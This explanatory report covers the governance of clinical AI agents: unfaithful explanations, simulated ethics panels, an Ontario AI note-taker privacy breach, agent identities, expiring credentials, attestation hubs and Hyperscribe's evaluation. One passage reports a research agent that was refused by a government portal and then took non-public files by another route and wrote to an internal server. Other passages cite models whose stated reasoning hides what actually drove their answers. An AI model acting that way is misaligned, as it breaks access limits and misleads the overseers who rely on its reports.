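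They also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, and warned hospitals against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The warning is sensible, but the 8.8% figure is weak support for it, because when a single model answered the same question ten times, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from wording.

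Studies outside medicine have found similar results. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests that plant hints can exaggerate the problem. Some weaknesses also fade. In 2023, researchers could steer models by always putting the right answer in the same position, but this had almost no effect on the three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested.

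### What a reviewer can learn from an unfaithful explanation

An explanation can be useful even if it did not influence the decision, because a reviewer can check its claims. If prognosis scores do overestimate how sick disabled patients are, a hospital should correct them, whatever made the advocate persona raise the point. Checking is essential, since Zohny found that the care ethicist persona had cited two studies inaccurately. Zohny also warns that users without legal expertise would need to verify the legal arbiter's claims independently.

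A reviewer can also look for contradictions, such as the consequentialist's two estimates or the ban that the lottery rule doesn't contain. This requires only time and a complete transcript, not access to the model.

Reading an agent's explanation can't show what drove the decision, what was left out, or whether the agent would treat a similar patient the same way. Suppose an agent turns down an 84-year-old for rehabilitation and gives limited mobility as the reason. The hospital could run the case 20 times as written and 20 times with the age changed to 64. If the agent refuses 18 times in the first set and 5 in the second, age affected the decision and the explanation should have included it. The hospital needs the unchanged runs because an agent's answer may vary by chance.

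Hosseini and colleagues used both methods. They read the models' reasoning, which usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside for fairness. They also reworded the random option and asked the allocation question on its own, and the preference for chance persisted. These tests make the stated reason more credible than the reasoning text alone would.

Some shortcuts don't appear in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a model that added 36 and 59 partly by recalling the approximate sum, but said it had used the carrying method taught in school when asked how it got the answer. Researchers discovered this by examining the model's internal workings, which a hospital that rents a closed model can't do. Where a decision follows a fixed rule, a hospital can avoid the problem by having code apply the rule, as MedDEx does. A hospital also needs a record like ClinGuard's to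 check whether an agent carried out an action.

### Who the panel speaks for

Simulated panels can raise objections before a meeting that a small committee would miss. ADEPT's personas went beyond the four options. The nurse proposed giving each patient five to seven days on a ventilator before any reassessment, and the disability-rights advocate outlined a different protocol. The complete transcript also lets outsiders challenge each argument, which they can't do when a committee records only its conclusion. For teaching, *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) put three AI personas, with care-based, duty-based and pragmatic views, into students' group discussions of ethics.

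The main objection is that the personas don't represent anyone. No disabled person chose the disability-rights advocate, and it will never need a ventilator. A hospital that consulted it might feel less need to invite someone who might need one. A well-argued speech also doesn't show moral judgement. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of mature moral reasoning, but some gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

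Whoever selects the personas also strongly influences the result. Neither of ADEPT's panels included a patient or a relative. A hospital that wanted a particular policy could try several panels and publish only the one that supported it. Hospitals should therefore disclose every panel they ran and who wrote the instructions, much as a religious hospital must disclose the principles behind its committee's advice.

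Finally, a family can ask a human committee member to explain the advice and can complain about it, but no simulated persona can be held responsible for its vote. Human committees don't make the final decision either, so this objection matters less if a doctor or board remains responsible. Even then, people could mistake a 4–2 result for a decision. Dickerson and colleagues also note that a model which keeps giving one answer hides reasonable disagreement. A hospital could avoid this by using the arguments and discarding the vote. Zohny presents ADEPT as a tool for exploration and education that should not replace human judgement.

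### Ethical reasoning modules and override conditions

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes building ethical review into the agents. Every agent would consult an ethical reasoning module, which would examine its decisions, discuss conflicts with it and store the exchange for auditors. Human override conditions would require a person to step in when a decision passed a set threshold, such as high risk or an irreversible outcome, and the system would record who stepped in. The other four proposals are profiles of each patient's values, review tools and training for ethics committees, a worldwide collection of test cases, and closely supervised trials in real clinics.

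An invented case illustrates the need. A 67-year-old's pancreatic cancer has spread despite two courses of treatment, and the patient wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds. An agent that recommends palliative care puts avoiding harm above the patient's wishes. If the agent gives the aggressive treatment, it respects those wishes, but the side effects hasten the patient's death.

An override condition for high-risk treatment would stop the second agent before it gave the drugs. It might miss the first agent, because a decision not to treat produces no drug order to stop, even though its outcome is just as irreversible. A hospital would have to write the condition to cover such decisions too, and define "high risk", since the proposal gives no numerical thresholds.

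Bisson and colleagues report no test of the module, the override conditions or any of the other four interventions. A hospital could test the override conditions by giving an agent cases on both sides of a threshold and counting how often it stopped for a person. The module would be harder to test because its log would include the agent's reasoning text, which may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. If the module were itself a language model, its objections could have the same problem.

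## An uninvited AI note-taker at an Ontario hospital, and how to tie actions to current authority

In September 2024, the transcription tool Otter.ai joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital, recorded them discussing seven patients and emailed out a summary. It got in through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier. The physician's access clearly should have ended with the job. The hard part is ensuring that a person or program checks whether access is still valid before a tool acts.

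### How the note-taker got in

The main source is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. Its account of events comes from the hospital, which the Commissioner does not name.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The physician leaves the hospital but stays on the invitation for the liver rounds |
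| September 2024 | The physician installs Otter.ai on a personal device |
| 23 September 2024 | The tool joins the rounds, records them and emails a summary with access to the transcript |
| 17 December 2024 | The hospital reports the breach to the Commissioner and writes to patients |
| June 2025 | The hospital revises its policy on information technology and begins new training |
| 27 October 2025 | The Commissioner sends eight recommendations |
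| 27 January 2026 | Deadline for the hospital to report its progress |

This was possible because the physician had joined the meeting group with a personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser didn't remove that address when the physician left. Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the usual exit procedure had no effect because the hospital had closed the physician's work email account, but the invitations were going to the personal one.

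Otter.ai can read its user's calendar, join the meetings listed there, transcribe them and send the results to the other participants without further instructions. The physician had not attended the rounds since leaving, so the tool joined without them. Its transcript contained the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven inpatients.

The hospital found out only because of the email. It was addressed to 65 people, but some said they never received it, so fewer than 65 got the patients' information, and the exact number is unknown. Fifty-three people confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appear to have left the hospital. If any of those 12 left before the meeting, the physician was not the only former colleague still on the list.

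If the tool had sent its summary only to the account holder, the hospital might never have learned of the recording. The hospital told the Commissioner that, to the best of its knowledge, the tool had not accessed any other hospital meetings through that calendar.

### Who could have noticed, and what the regulator asked for

The meeting invitation was a permission that should have ended in June 2023. The staff who handled the physician's departure could have looked for it, and the organiser could have noticed the physician's name before any later meeting. On the day, the host or another participant could have checked who was in the call. The physician could also have remembered the invitation when giving a new tool access to a calendar that contained hospital meetings. The physician had completed privacy training in 2021 and 2022, but it did not cover AI tools.

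Afterwards, the hospital cancelled the invitation, blocked tools like Otter.ai on its own network, and added AI to its training and policies. Most of these measures would not have prevented the incident. The physician had already left the staff, so new training would not have reached them, and a block on the hospital's network does not stop a tool running elsewhere. Under the revised policy, staff should also check the participant list for unapproved AI tools and remove them before discussing patients, which does address this case.

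Two of the Commissioner's recommendations would have helped most. One is an audit to confirm that when someone stops working at the hospital, all their access ends immediately, including calendar invitations. The other is a virtual lobby for every online meeting about patients, where the host must admit each participant by hand. A lobby can work even if everyone has forgotten the earlier steps, although a host with dozens of people waiting may admit them all without reading the names.

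The Commissioner also told the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly to delete the recording. The hospital had left this to the physician, who did not respond to the request, so 13 months after the meeting it still had no confirmation that the company had deleted anything. The Commissioner said that in future the hospital's privacy office should contact such companies itself, and immediately. The remaining recommendations were to deal with the 12 unconfirmed copies of the email, require hospital devices for hospital work, align oversight of AI note-takers with the Commissioner's guidance, and warn staff that a breach can lead to financial penalties. Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner publishes new guidance for AI scribes in healthcare sector* reports that the Commissioner has since issued general guidance on these tools.

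### What an agent able to act would add

Scassa describes Otter.ai as the physician's AI agent because it acted without the physician's involvement. It was still a simple tool that followed one routine of joining a meeting, transcribing and summarising it, and emailing the results. It could not open a chart or place an order. The breach exposed private information but did not change anyone's treatment.

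Suppose the physician had instead connected an agent that arranges follow-up care, and the hospital had left the physician's health-record account open. Based on the discussion, the agent might have ordered a scan for one patient and stopped a drug for another. Nurses would have seen these instructions under a familiar doctor's name. Someone would then have had to trace every order and reassess every affected patient, because deleting an email would not have undone the orders.

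The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition of American health care organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. Its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) distinguishes between what a system may decide and what it can do. A system that mostly advises people but has tools for acting may be more dangerous than one with more decision-making authority and no such tools.

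An agent may also look for another way in when a system refuses it. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that was studying public spending on medicines in Australia in June 2026. After a government statistics portal repeatedly refused its requests, the agent retrieved non-public files by another route. According to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, the agent also wrote records to an internal server. Officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data. Otter.ai, by contrast, only followed a link it had been given. A hospital that removes a more capable agent from one list also has to make sure that its other systems will refuse that agent.

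### A separate identity for each agent

Many hospitals apparently let agents use a clinician's access, an arrangement called "delegated clinical identity". Brinsa reports that in the survey sponsored by the security company Imprivata, 35% of the organisations run agents in clinical workflows this way. Another 46% combine it with service accounts, which are logins made for software, and 16% use service accounts alone.

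Brinsa points out that the survey's 72% figure for unapproved deployment counts organisations where this happens at least occasionally, so it does not show that 72% of the tools are unapproved. The figure also covers all kinds of AI tools. When asked how their organisations set up agents, 37% of respondents acknowledged ad hoc or unapproved deployment, which is probably the better figure for agents. Imprivata's report does not give a response rate or explain how respondents were recruited.

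The respondents' confidence is harder to explain. About 86% were fairly confident that they can fully control what their agents do today, yet only 17% thought existing approaches to identity would work without adaptation, as *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) also reports. Both views could be right if the other hospitals have already adapted their systems, but that seems unlikely because so many agents use clinicians' access.

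An agent that works through a person's account usually has more access than it needs. If it uses a doctor's account to summarise charts, for example, it can also prescribe. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide would forbid AI systems from working under shared human accounts. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) divides the handling of a referral into four roles: reading the document, suggesting a destination, placing the case in a queue and updating the record. A hospital could grant an agent the first two and withhold the others.

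A separate identity also makes the audit trail more useful. The council's guide requires each entry to name both the agent and the person who authorised it to run. But *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) reports a November 2026 test which found that an audit trail can credit actions to the wrong agent unless the system verifies each agent's identity.

### An inventory with named owners

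The hospital also needs a list of its agents. For each one, the list should give its tasks, the systems it can reach, every account and key it uses, and a named owner. When an owner leaves, the hospital would either appoint a new one or switch the agent off the same day.

A list of agents includes only those that people have registered, and nobody at the Ontario hospital would have registered a tool that a former colleague had installed at home. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, therefore recommends regularly comparing the list with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the list. In online meetings, the lobby similarly keeps out anyone the host has not admitted.

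### Permissions that expire

The Ontario hospital relied on someone remembering to end access. An expiry date would have ended it automatically unless someone renewed it. If invitations to the rounds had lapsed every 90 days, and nobody had renewed the physician's after June 2023, the physician's access would have ended by late September that year, about 12 months before the recording.

Agents need much shorter time limits on their access because they work faster. CyberScoop reports that the six agencies want agents to use short-lived credentials. Their guidance also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts. In one of its invented examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and payments, and never reviews that access after launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to alter contracts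 and approve payments. These actions trigger no alarm because they appear in the log as a trusted agent's usual work.

Expiry has drawbacks too. People who must renew dozens of permissions every month will start renewing them without looking. If a credential expires while an agent is halfway through a discharge, a person has to find out what is left to do. A sensible compromise would be to give an agent access to one patient's record for one task, and to end that access when the task is finished or after a few hours, whichever comes first.

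### A way to revoke them that someone has tested

Turning off an agent's account may not stop work it has already started. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide calls for the ability to interrupt an agent partway through a series of actions, hold the remaining actions for human review, and preserve the evidence. The hospital should make specific staff responsible for this and test it at least once a year.

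The guide also calls for more than one person to authorise high-impact uses of the control that pauses or disables an AI system. This protects against a mistaken or malicious shutdown, but it could delay a necessary one in the middle of the night. A hospital could let one person on duty pause an agent but require two people to restart it.

A hospital could run a drill in which it creates a fictitious doctor, gives them the usual accounts, invitations and agents, and then processes their departure. An hour later, staff would try to use everything the doctor had access to. If the doctor had also joined a meeting group with a personal email address, the drill would have exposed the Ontario fault without involving any patients.

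Even with all these controls, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any work with patient records. The council's guide accepts clinical agents as long as a person approves consequential actions, including orders, messages to patients and changes to the record. The agencies were writing for every sector, including defence, and a hospital knows more about its own tasks. But a hospital that has never tried to revoke an agent's access has little basis for ignoring their advice.

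### Attestation: fresh evidence before each irreversible act

Expiry and revocation still leave a period in which a permission is wrong but active. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) proposes that the agent prove again, before every designated high-risk action, that the action is justified. The proof consists of attestations, which are signed statements from whoever is entitled to vouch for a fact.

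The idea comes from older institutions. A doctor in the United States can prescribe a controlled drug, such as a strong opioid, only with a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions, and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A different authority vouches for each. A notarised document similarly names the date, the parties and the transaction, so nobody can use it for a different deal. Salfeld-Nebgen also cites the separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every part of a sensitive transaction.

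In the proposed system, the agent plans freely but cannot carry out the designated actions. It works as a courier:

1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub returns a random identifier for that request and a list of the attestations it needs.
2. The agent asks each source to check one condition. The source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, using a key that only it holds.
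3. The agent brings the answers to the hub. The hub checks that every signature is genuine, that every identifier matches, that no answer has expired and that none is missing. It then applies a deterministic rule to the facts.
4. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. Either way, it adds the decision to a log that shows later tampering.

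The agent can't forge an answer because it does not have the sources' keys, and it can't reuse an answer from one patient's prescription for another's because the identifier would not match. Sources could include a hospital's medical staff office, which would confirm that a doctor still works there. In September 2024, that office could not have truthfully confirmed this for the physician in Ontario.

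ClinGuard also separates proposing an action from carrying it out, but its sentinel makes all the checks itself, using data that ClinGuard has gathered. Under attestation, the hub relies on separate sources, so an attacker who deceives it about one fact cannot thereby supply the others. But this requires every source to build and maintain a service that can sign answers.

### A controlled drug, from request to decision

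In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent concludes that a patient needs a controlled drug. It collects attestations from the health record, a drug-interaction service and a service that checks DEA licences. The hub approves the prescription only if all these conditions hold:

- The interaction check is clear.
- The DEA licence is valid and, for a controlled drug, covers that class of drug.
- The patient is at least 18.
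- If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the hub has already authorised and carried out the release of their medical records.

The last condition shows how one action can depend on another. When the hub completes an action, it issues a signed receipt, and the agent presents the receipt as evidence for the next action. A hospital could use these receipts to stop an agent from prescribing before the old records have been released.

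The rule does not cover whether the patient needs the drug or whether the dose is right. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the system enforces whatever rule the institution writes and cannot determine whether that rule is correct. It also cannot verify that the agent's request matches what a doctor or patient wanted. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rule for that step.

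Another weakness is that the interaction service's sample attestation does not name the patient or the drug. It contains only the identifier, the expiry time and two results: the check was clear, and the drug is a controlled substance. If the agent asked the service about the wrong drug, the hub would still receive a genuine signature and a matching identifier, and could not detect the mistake from the attestation. The service should therefore get the details of the request from the hub, or include the patient, drug and dose in the statement it signs.

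A signature also proves only who made a statement. If a chart contains a false penicillin allergy, the health record system will sign it just as it would a true one. A signed statement can also become false before it expires. If an attestation of a doctor's licence is valid until 12:05 and the doctor loses the licence at 12:03, the prescription can still go through at 12:04. A shorter validity period narrows this gap but makes it more likely that one attestation will expire before the agent has collected the others.

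Depending on several sources also makes the system less available. Suppose each of the three services answers 99% of requests in time, and their failures are unrelated. All three will answer in time for about 97% of requests (0.99³), so the hub would refuse roughly three in every hundred valid prescriptions. Staff would need another way to issue those, with equally strict checks so that it doesn't become the easiest route for a bad prescription.

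Salfeld-Nebgen has built a prototype called the Zero-Trust Action Hub, whose code has been public since May 2026. The paper reports no trials, speed measurements or staged attacks, so the prototype remains a proof of concept.

The slogan in the paper's title is also too simple. Salfeld-Nebgen argues that institutions govern powerful people by controlling what they do rather than how they think. That is true of a single prescription, but a DEA registration is a judgement about a person, and hospitals examine doctors' qualifications and review their work for years. An agent that always proves it is authorized to act could still have poor judgement, and its hospital would need another way to find that out.

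### The same approval rule in a software company

Salfeld-Nebgen's other example comes from software development, where an agent has written a new feature and wants to release it to customers. It is an invented case, like the prescription, but it builds on approval steps that many software teams already use. The hub asks three sources for evidence: the system that tests the code, the system in which colleagues review it, and a security scanner. It allows the release if:

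- the code has passed its tests, and the tests exercise at least 80% of it;
- at least two reviewers have approved it, and none of their comments remain unresolved;
- the scanner has found no critical or high-severity weaknesses.

Suppose the tests pass and cover 94.2% of the code, but only one reviewer has approved the change. The agent can argue that the change is small and urgent, but its argument is not an input to the rule, so it must still find a second reviewer.

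That part applies directly to hospitals. If policy requires a pharmacist to approve a high-risk order, the approval should come from the pharmacist's own account, apply to that exact order, and reach the hub without the agent being able to write or edit it. If the approval is missing, the hub should refuse the order, whatever reason the agent gives for going ahead.

Hospital checks also share the weaknesses of software checks. Two approvals don't prove that either reviewer read the code change, just as a doctor's signature doesn't prove that they checked a draft order. Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests ran, not whether they looked for the right faults. Similarly, an interaction check can find no problem with a drug that won't help the patient.

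Medicine is harder than software in two ways. A software team can test the exact version it plans to release, but a patient's kidneys may get worse between the blood test and the dose. A company can also often restore the previous version of a program when a release goes wrong, whereas a nurse cannot take back an injection. For actions like injections, the hospital should set expiry times according to how quickly each fact can change. An attestation of the patient's age could last all day, but one for a potassium level may need a fresh blood test.

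## Hyperscribe: continuous evaluation of an agent in use

Hyperscribe is an AI agent that listens to a medical visit and updates the patient's chart during the visit. Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company, built it into its own electronic health record (EHR) software, and medical practices already use it with patients. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, April 2026) explains how the company tests new versions on a fixed set of 823 cases and collects clinicians' comments after release. Few developers have published this much about an agent in use. However, four of the nine authors work for Canvas, the other five helped with the scoring, and Canvas paid for the study.

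### From speech to a chart update

The agent processes the recording in short segments, taking a median of 8.1 seconds for each. Suppose a doctor says, "Let's raise your lisinopril to 20 milligrams and check your potassium in two weeks."

1. Speech recognition software produces a transcript that labels each speaker.
2. A language model picks out the clinical instructions, which here are a new prescription and a blood test.
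3. The model turns each instruction into a form with fixed fields, such as drug and dose, and software matches the entries to standard medical codes.
4. Hyperscribe combines the form with the patient's chart and produces a command, which is one defined change to the record. This sentence would produce two commands, "Prescribe" and "Lab Order".

If the patient mentions ten minutes later that a specialist has already raised the dose, the agent can revise the earlier command. It gets the full chart only at the last stage, because a model given old diagnoses too early may write them into today's visit.

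Shah and colleagues argue that this design makes the agent governable. The agent can issue only commands from a fixed list, in a fixed format. It keeps the result of every stage, so if the chart wrongly lists 200 milligrams, an engineer can check whether the mistake first appeared in the transcript, the instruction or the form, and then correct only that stage. Developers can also score any version and compare its score with the previous version's.

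The fixed list of commands prevents unexpected kinds of action, but it includes "Prescribe", and a wrong prescription can still be a valid command. The study doesn't explain who must approve a prescription before it takes effect, or report how often clinicians corrected or deleted commands. Someone also has to turn on the detailed log, and even with good logs, some faults are hard to trace. The study lists "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a problem needing long investigation, but doesn't give its frequency or outcome. Putting one patient's information in another's chart is among the worst mistakes a record system can make, and a hospital considering Hyperscribe should ask what happened.

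In the study, Canvas chose the tests, ran them and decided what to release. That makes the agent governable by its vendor. To govern it too, a hospital would need access to the logs, advance notice of changes and a way to refuse them. The source code is public, so outsiders can at least examine how the agent works.

### How 20 clinicians' opinions became a score

Each test case is part of a visit, with a transcript, the note as it stood at that point and the patient's history. 736 of the cases come from real visits by 168 patients, and a language model wrote the other 87. Clinicians who were not told which cases were synthetic recognised 86% of the synthetic ones they judged, partly because nobody in them interrupted or went off topic. Synthetic cases can cover rare situations, but they are a poor test of how an agent handles ordinary conversation.

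Two of the 20 clinicians separately wrote a rubric for each case, a list of things a good note should contain, with a weight for each. That gave 1,646 rubrics. A language model then reads a note and judges how far it meets each criterion, from 0 to 1. The same team gives the formula in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026):

S = 100 × Σwᵢsᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and sᵢ is how well the note meets it. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the new lisinopril dose, 3 for covering everything important in the conversation and 2 for not repeating what the chart already says. A note that has the dose, covers half of what was important and repeats nothing scores 100 × (5 + 1.5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 85%.

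Before writing a rubric, the clinician compared three to five versions of the note and picked the best and the worst. The model then used the rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. This is a sensible test of whether software can apply a doctor's opinion consistently. But only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics clinicians wrote passed, and the accepted rubrics separate good notes from bad ones partly because the team discarded those that didn't. One clinician described looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the rule.

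Clinicians also disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues ranked ten notes per case by each clinician's rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. For the last three versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau was 0.38 to 0.43. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.4 would mean that two rubrics put 70% of pairs of notes in the same order. Rubrics written by a language model agreed with the clinicians' rubrics about as well (0.42 to 0.46) and cost about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. Using model-written rubrics could greatly extend testing, although two rubrics can rank notes in the same order and still miss different mistakes.

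### Why the score rose from 84% to 95%

The team tested seven versions, generating ten notes per case with each.

| Main change | Median score | A quarter of scores were below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Stricter data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Instructions detected section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
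| Smaller models for simple stages | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Almost all of the improvement came when the developers switched to newer language models. Three rounds of their own engineering left the median score slightly lower, though the third round probably helped the weakest notes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better models seem to have contributed more than changes to prompts or formats. The scores therefore show that the benchmark can detect a large change in quality, but they are much weaker evidence that the cycle of feedback and repair produced it.

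The median also doesn't show a group of very bad results. After the switch, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, was still about 28 points. If nine scores in ten were 95%, the tenth would have to be close to zero to produce that much variation. Odd rubrics may explain some of the low scores, but a hospital should ask to see the lowest-scoring notes before relying on the median.

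At least a quarter of scores in each of the last three versions were 100%, so further improvement will be hard to measure with this benchmark. A note with a dangerous mistake can also score high. The typical rubric has five criteria, and if they have equal weights, a note that fails one scores 80%, whether the failure is a repeated sentence or the wrong dose.

The benchmark measures whether the note matches the conversation. Shah and colleagues state that it doesn't assess clinical reasoning or what happens to patients, so the main study's phrase "clinical quality" overstates what was measured. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug and the agent records it accurately, the note should get full marks. Each case also starts from a finished transcript, so the score can't reveal a misheard drug name. Only 4.4% of the cases were high-acuity, meaning the patient was seriously ill.

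Treatment plans were the hardest part to score. Clinicians had particular trouble writing criteria for medication changes, follow-up appointments and imaging orders, and one found that the rubrics became "very generic". These are also the parts of a visit that lead to commands that directly affect the patient. A hospital could reasonably rely on the score when deciding whether to let Hyperscribe draft a patient's history. It would need separate tests for prescriptions and orders, with a pharmacist or specialist deciding which errors are unacceptable.

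### What 99.6% completion means

Across the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note ran into at least one error. Usually the language model had returned its answer in the wrong format or put the wrong type of value in a field. Hyperscribe automatically tries again, up to three times for a formatting problem, and this fixed 94.2% of errors. If each affected attempt counts as one error, the share that still failed is:

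6.6% × (100% − 94.2%) = 6.6% × 5.8% = 0.38%

That leaves 99.6% of attempts complete. In 10,000 attempts, about 660 would have an error, retries would rescue 622 and 38 would fail.

These errors are technical failures that software can detect automatically. A note that wrongly attributes a father's illness to the patient still counts as complete if it is in the correct format. The 38 failures may be easier for a hospital to handle than mistakes like this, because a doctor who expected an update can see that it is missing.

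### What 107 comments can and cannot measure

Between September and December 2025, Canvas collected 107 comments from clinicians using Hyperscribe in real visits. Error reports made up 78.6% of the September comments and 30% of the December ones, while praise rose from 14.3% to 45%. The company credits this shift to its repairs.

Some repairs seem to have worked. One clinician complained that the agent had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. Engineers traced the fault to vague instructions at the second stage, rewrote them and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints of this kind then fell to two. Because the team made both changes, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Comments also revealed problems that no rubric could detect, such as users being unable to stop a paused recording.

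But these percentages are shares of comments, and calculating an error rate requires the number of visits. Suppose, with invented figures, that clinicians reported 11 errors in 1,000 September visits and 6 in 300 December visits. The reported error rate would have risen from 1.1% to 2%, even if errors became a smaller share of the comments because more people sent praise. Clinicians may also stop reporting a fault they have learned to work around. The study gives no monthly totals, but its percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and the comments came from early adopters.

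A random sample, like the one suggested for READY's unreviewed results, would give a better measure if a clinician compared each recording with its commands. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in the summer of 2024 that came closer to this. Thirty-one physicians used an AI note-writer for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for false additions, omissions, inventions and bias. They also rated how much harm each error could do if uncorrected.

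### When the model changes after approval

A hospital might approve the fourth version of Hyperscribe after months of local testing. The fifth version runs on different models, and its median benchmark score is 11 points higher. But the hospital's test results apply only to the fourth version, and the next change could make Hyperscribe worse.

A new version of the agent can make fewer errors overall and still make new ones. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 10 of the hospital's 200 test cases and the new one in 6, but the old version handled 3 of those 6 correctly. Staff have learned to check for the old version's errors, but not yet for the three new ones. The hospital should compare the versions case by case and have a clinician read every note that got worse.

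Vendors also change models to save money. In the sixth version, Canvas gave the simpler stages to smaller models, which cut running costs by an estimated 20% to 30% and barely changed the median score. That seems a reasonable trade, though the benchmark is weakest on treatment plans, where a small loss of quality could do the most harm. The published scores also combine notes from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Clinicians preferred the Anthropic notes without knowing which company's model had written them, so a hospital needs the results for the model it will run.

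Retesting is cheap once the rubrics exist. The clinicians spent 919 hours on them, worth about $92,000 at the study's rate of $100 an hour. Computing for all seven versions cost about $25,000, or roughly $3,600 each. At the same computing cost per case, a hospital with 100 cases of its own would pay about $440 per version, plus the time of the clinicians who read the results. The hospital should also keep the scoring model fixed. If that model changes, the hospital has to rescore some old notes to tell whether a change in scores came from the notes or from the scoring.

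After a model update, even one within a pre-agreed change plan, the hospital would ideally keep using the old version while the new one runs in shadow mode, and collect a new baseline for any automatic alarms. It would also be able to return to the old version for as long as the vendor supports it. Hyperscribe used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 for live visits because slower reasoning models would have caused delays. Both models are now more than a year old, so a hospital buying the agent today should ask which models it runs on and whether the published scores still apply.

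### Monitoring after launch

An agent's performance can also change when its vendor has changed nothing. Baydili and colleagues name shifts in patients, clinical practice, equipment and coding systems as possible causes. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) reports that alerts from an older prediction tool, a widely used sepsis model, rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. Testing new versions would not have caught this, because there was no new version. Staff would have had to notice it on the wards. Baydili and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy in different groups of patients, missing data and how often people override the system.

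Published studies rarely describe such arrangements. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. This doesn't prove Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" at launch, because a hospital may monitor a tool without writing about it, and many studies end before routine use begins. Canvas's account is still useful, if only because other hospitals can't copy a procedure that nobody has described.

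### What trials in live care have found

In a review published in November 2026, Ardic found that evidence on clinical agents still consists largely of technical tests, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few prospective evaluations in routine practice. Prospective evaluations follow patients or staff from the start instead of using old records. Xu, Ko and Kvedar graded 29 agents from E0, for no peer-reviewed evaluation, to E3, for a randomised or similar trial with results that matter to patients. Twenty were at E0, nine at E1 and none higher. Some of the 29 only handle bills or appointments, so a trial of patients' health would make little sense for them.

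Conventional medical AI has a similar gap. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* presents MIRA, an agent that treated more than 500 past emergency patients in simulation, ordering tests, prescribing drugs and arranging admissions in a copy of a health record. It performed as well as or better than the physicians it was compared with. No patient received treatment based on its decisions, so the experiment could not show how those decisions would have affected patients.

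The largest recent trial in live care tested software that advises but does not act. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients in Kenya and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model in the health record. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but chance could explain the difference.

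The AI group wrote better notes, with about 70% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, but the trial could not show that patients recovered more often. The same could be true of Hyperscribe, whose scores measure only the notes. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, which helps explain why so few developers have evidence on patient outcomes.

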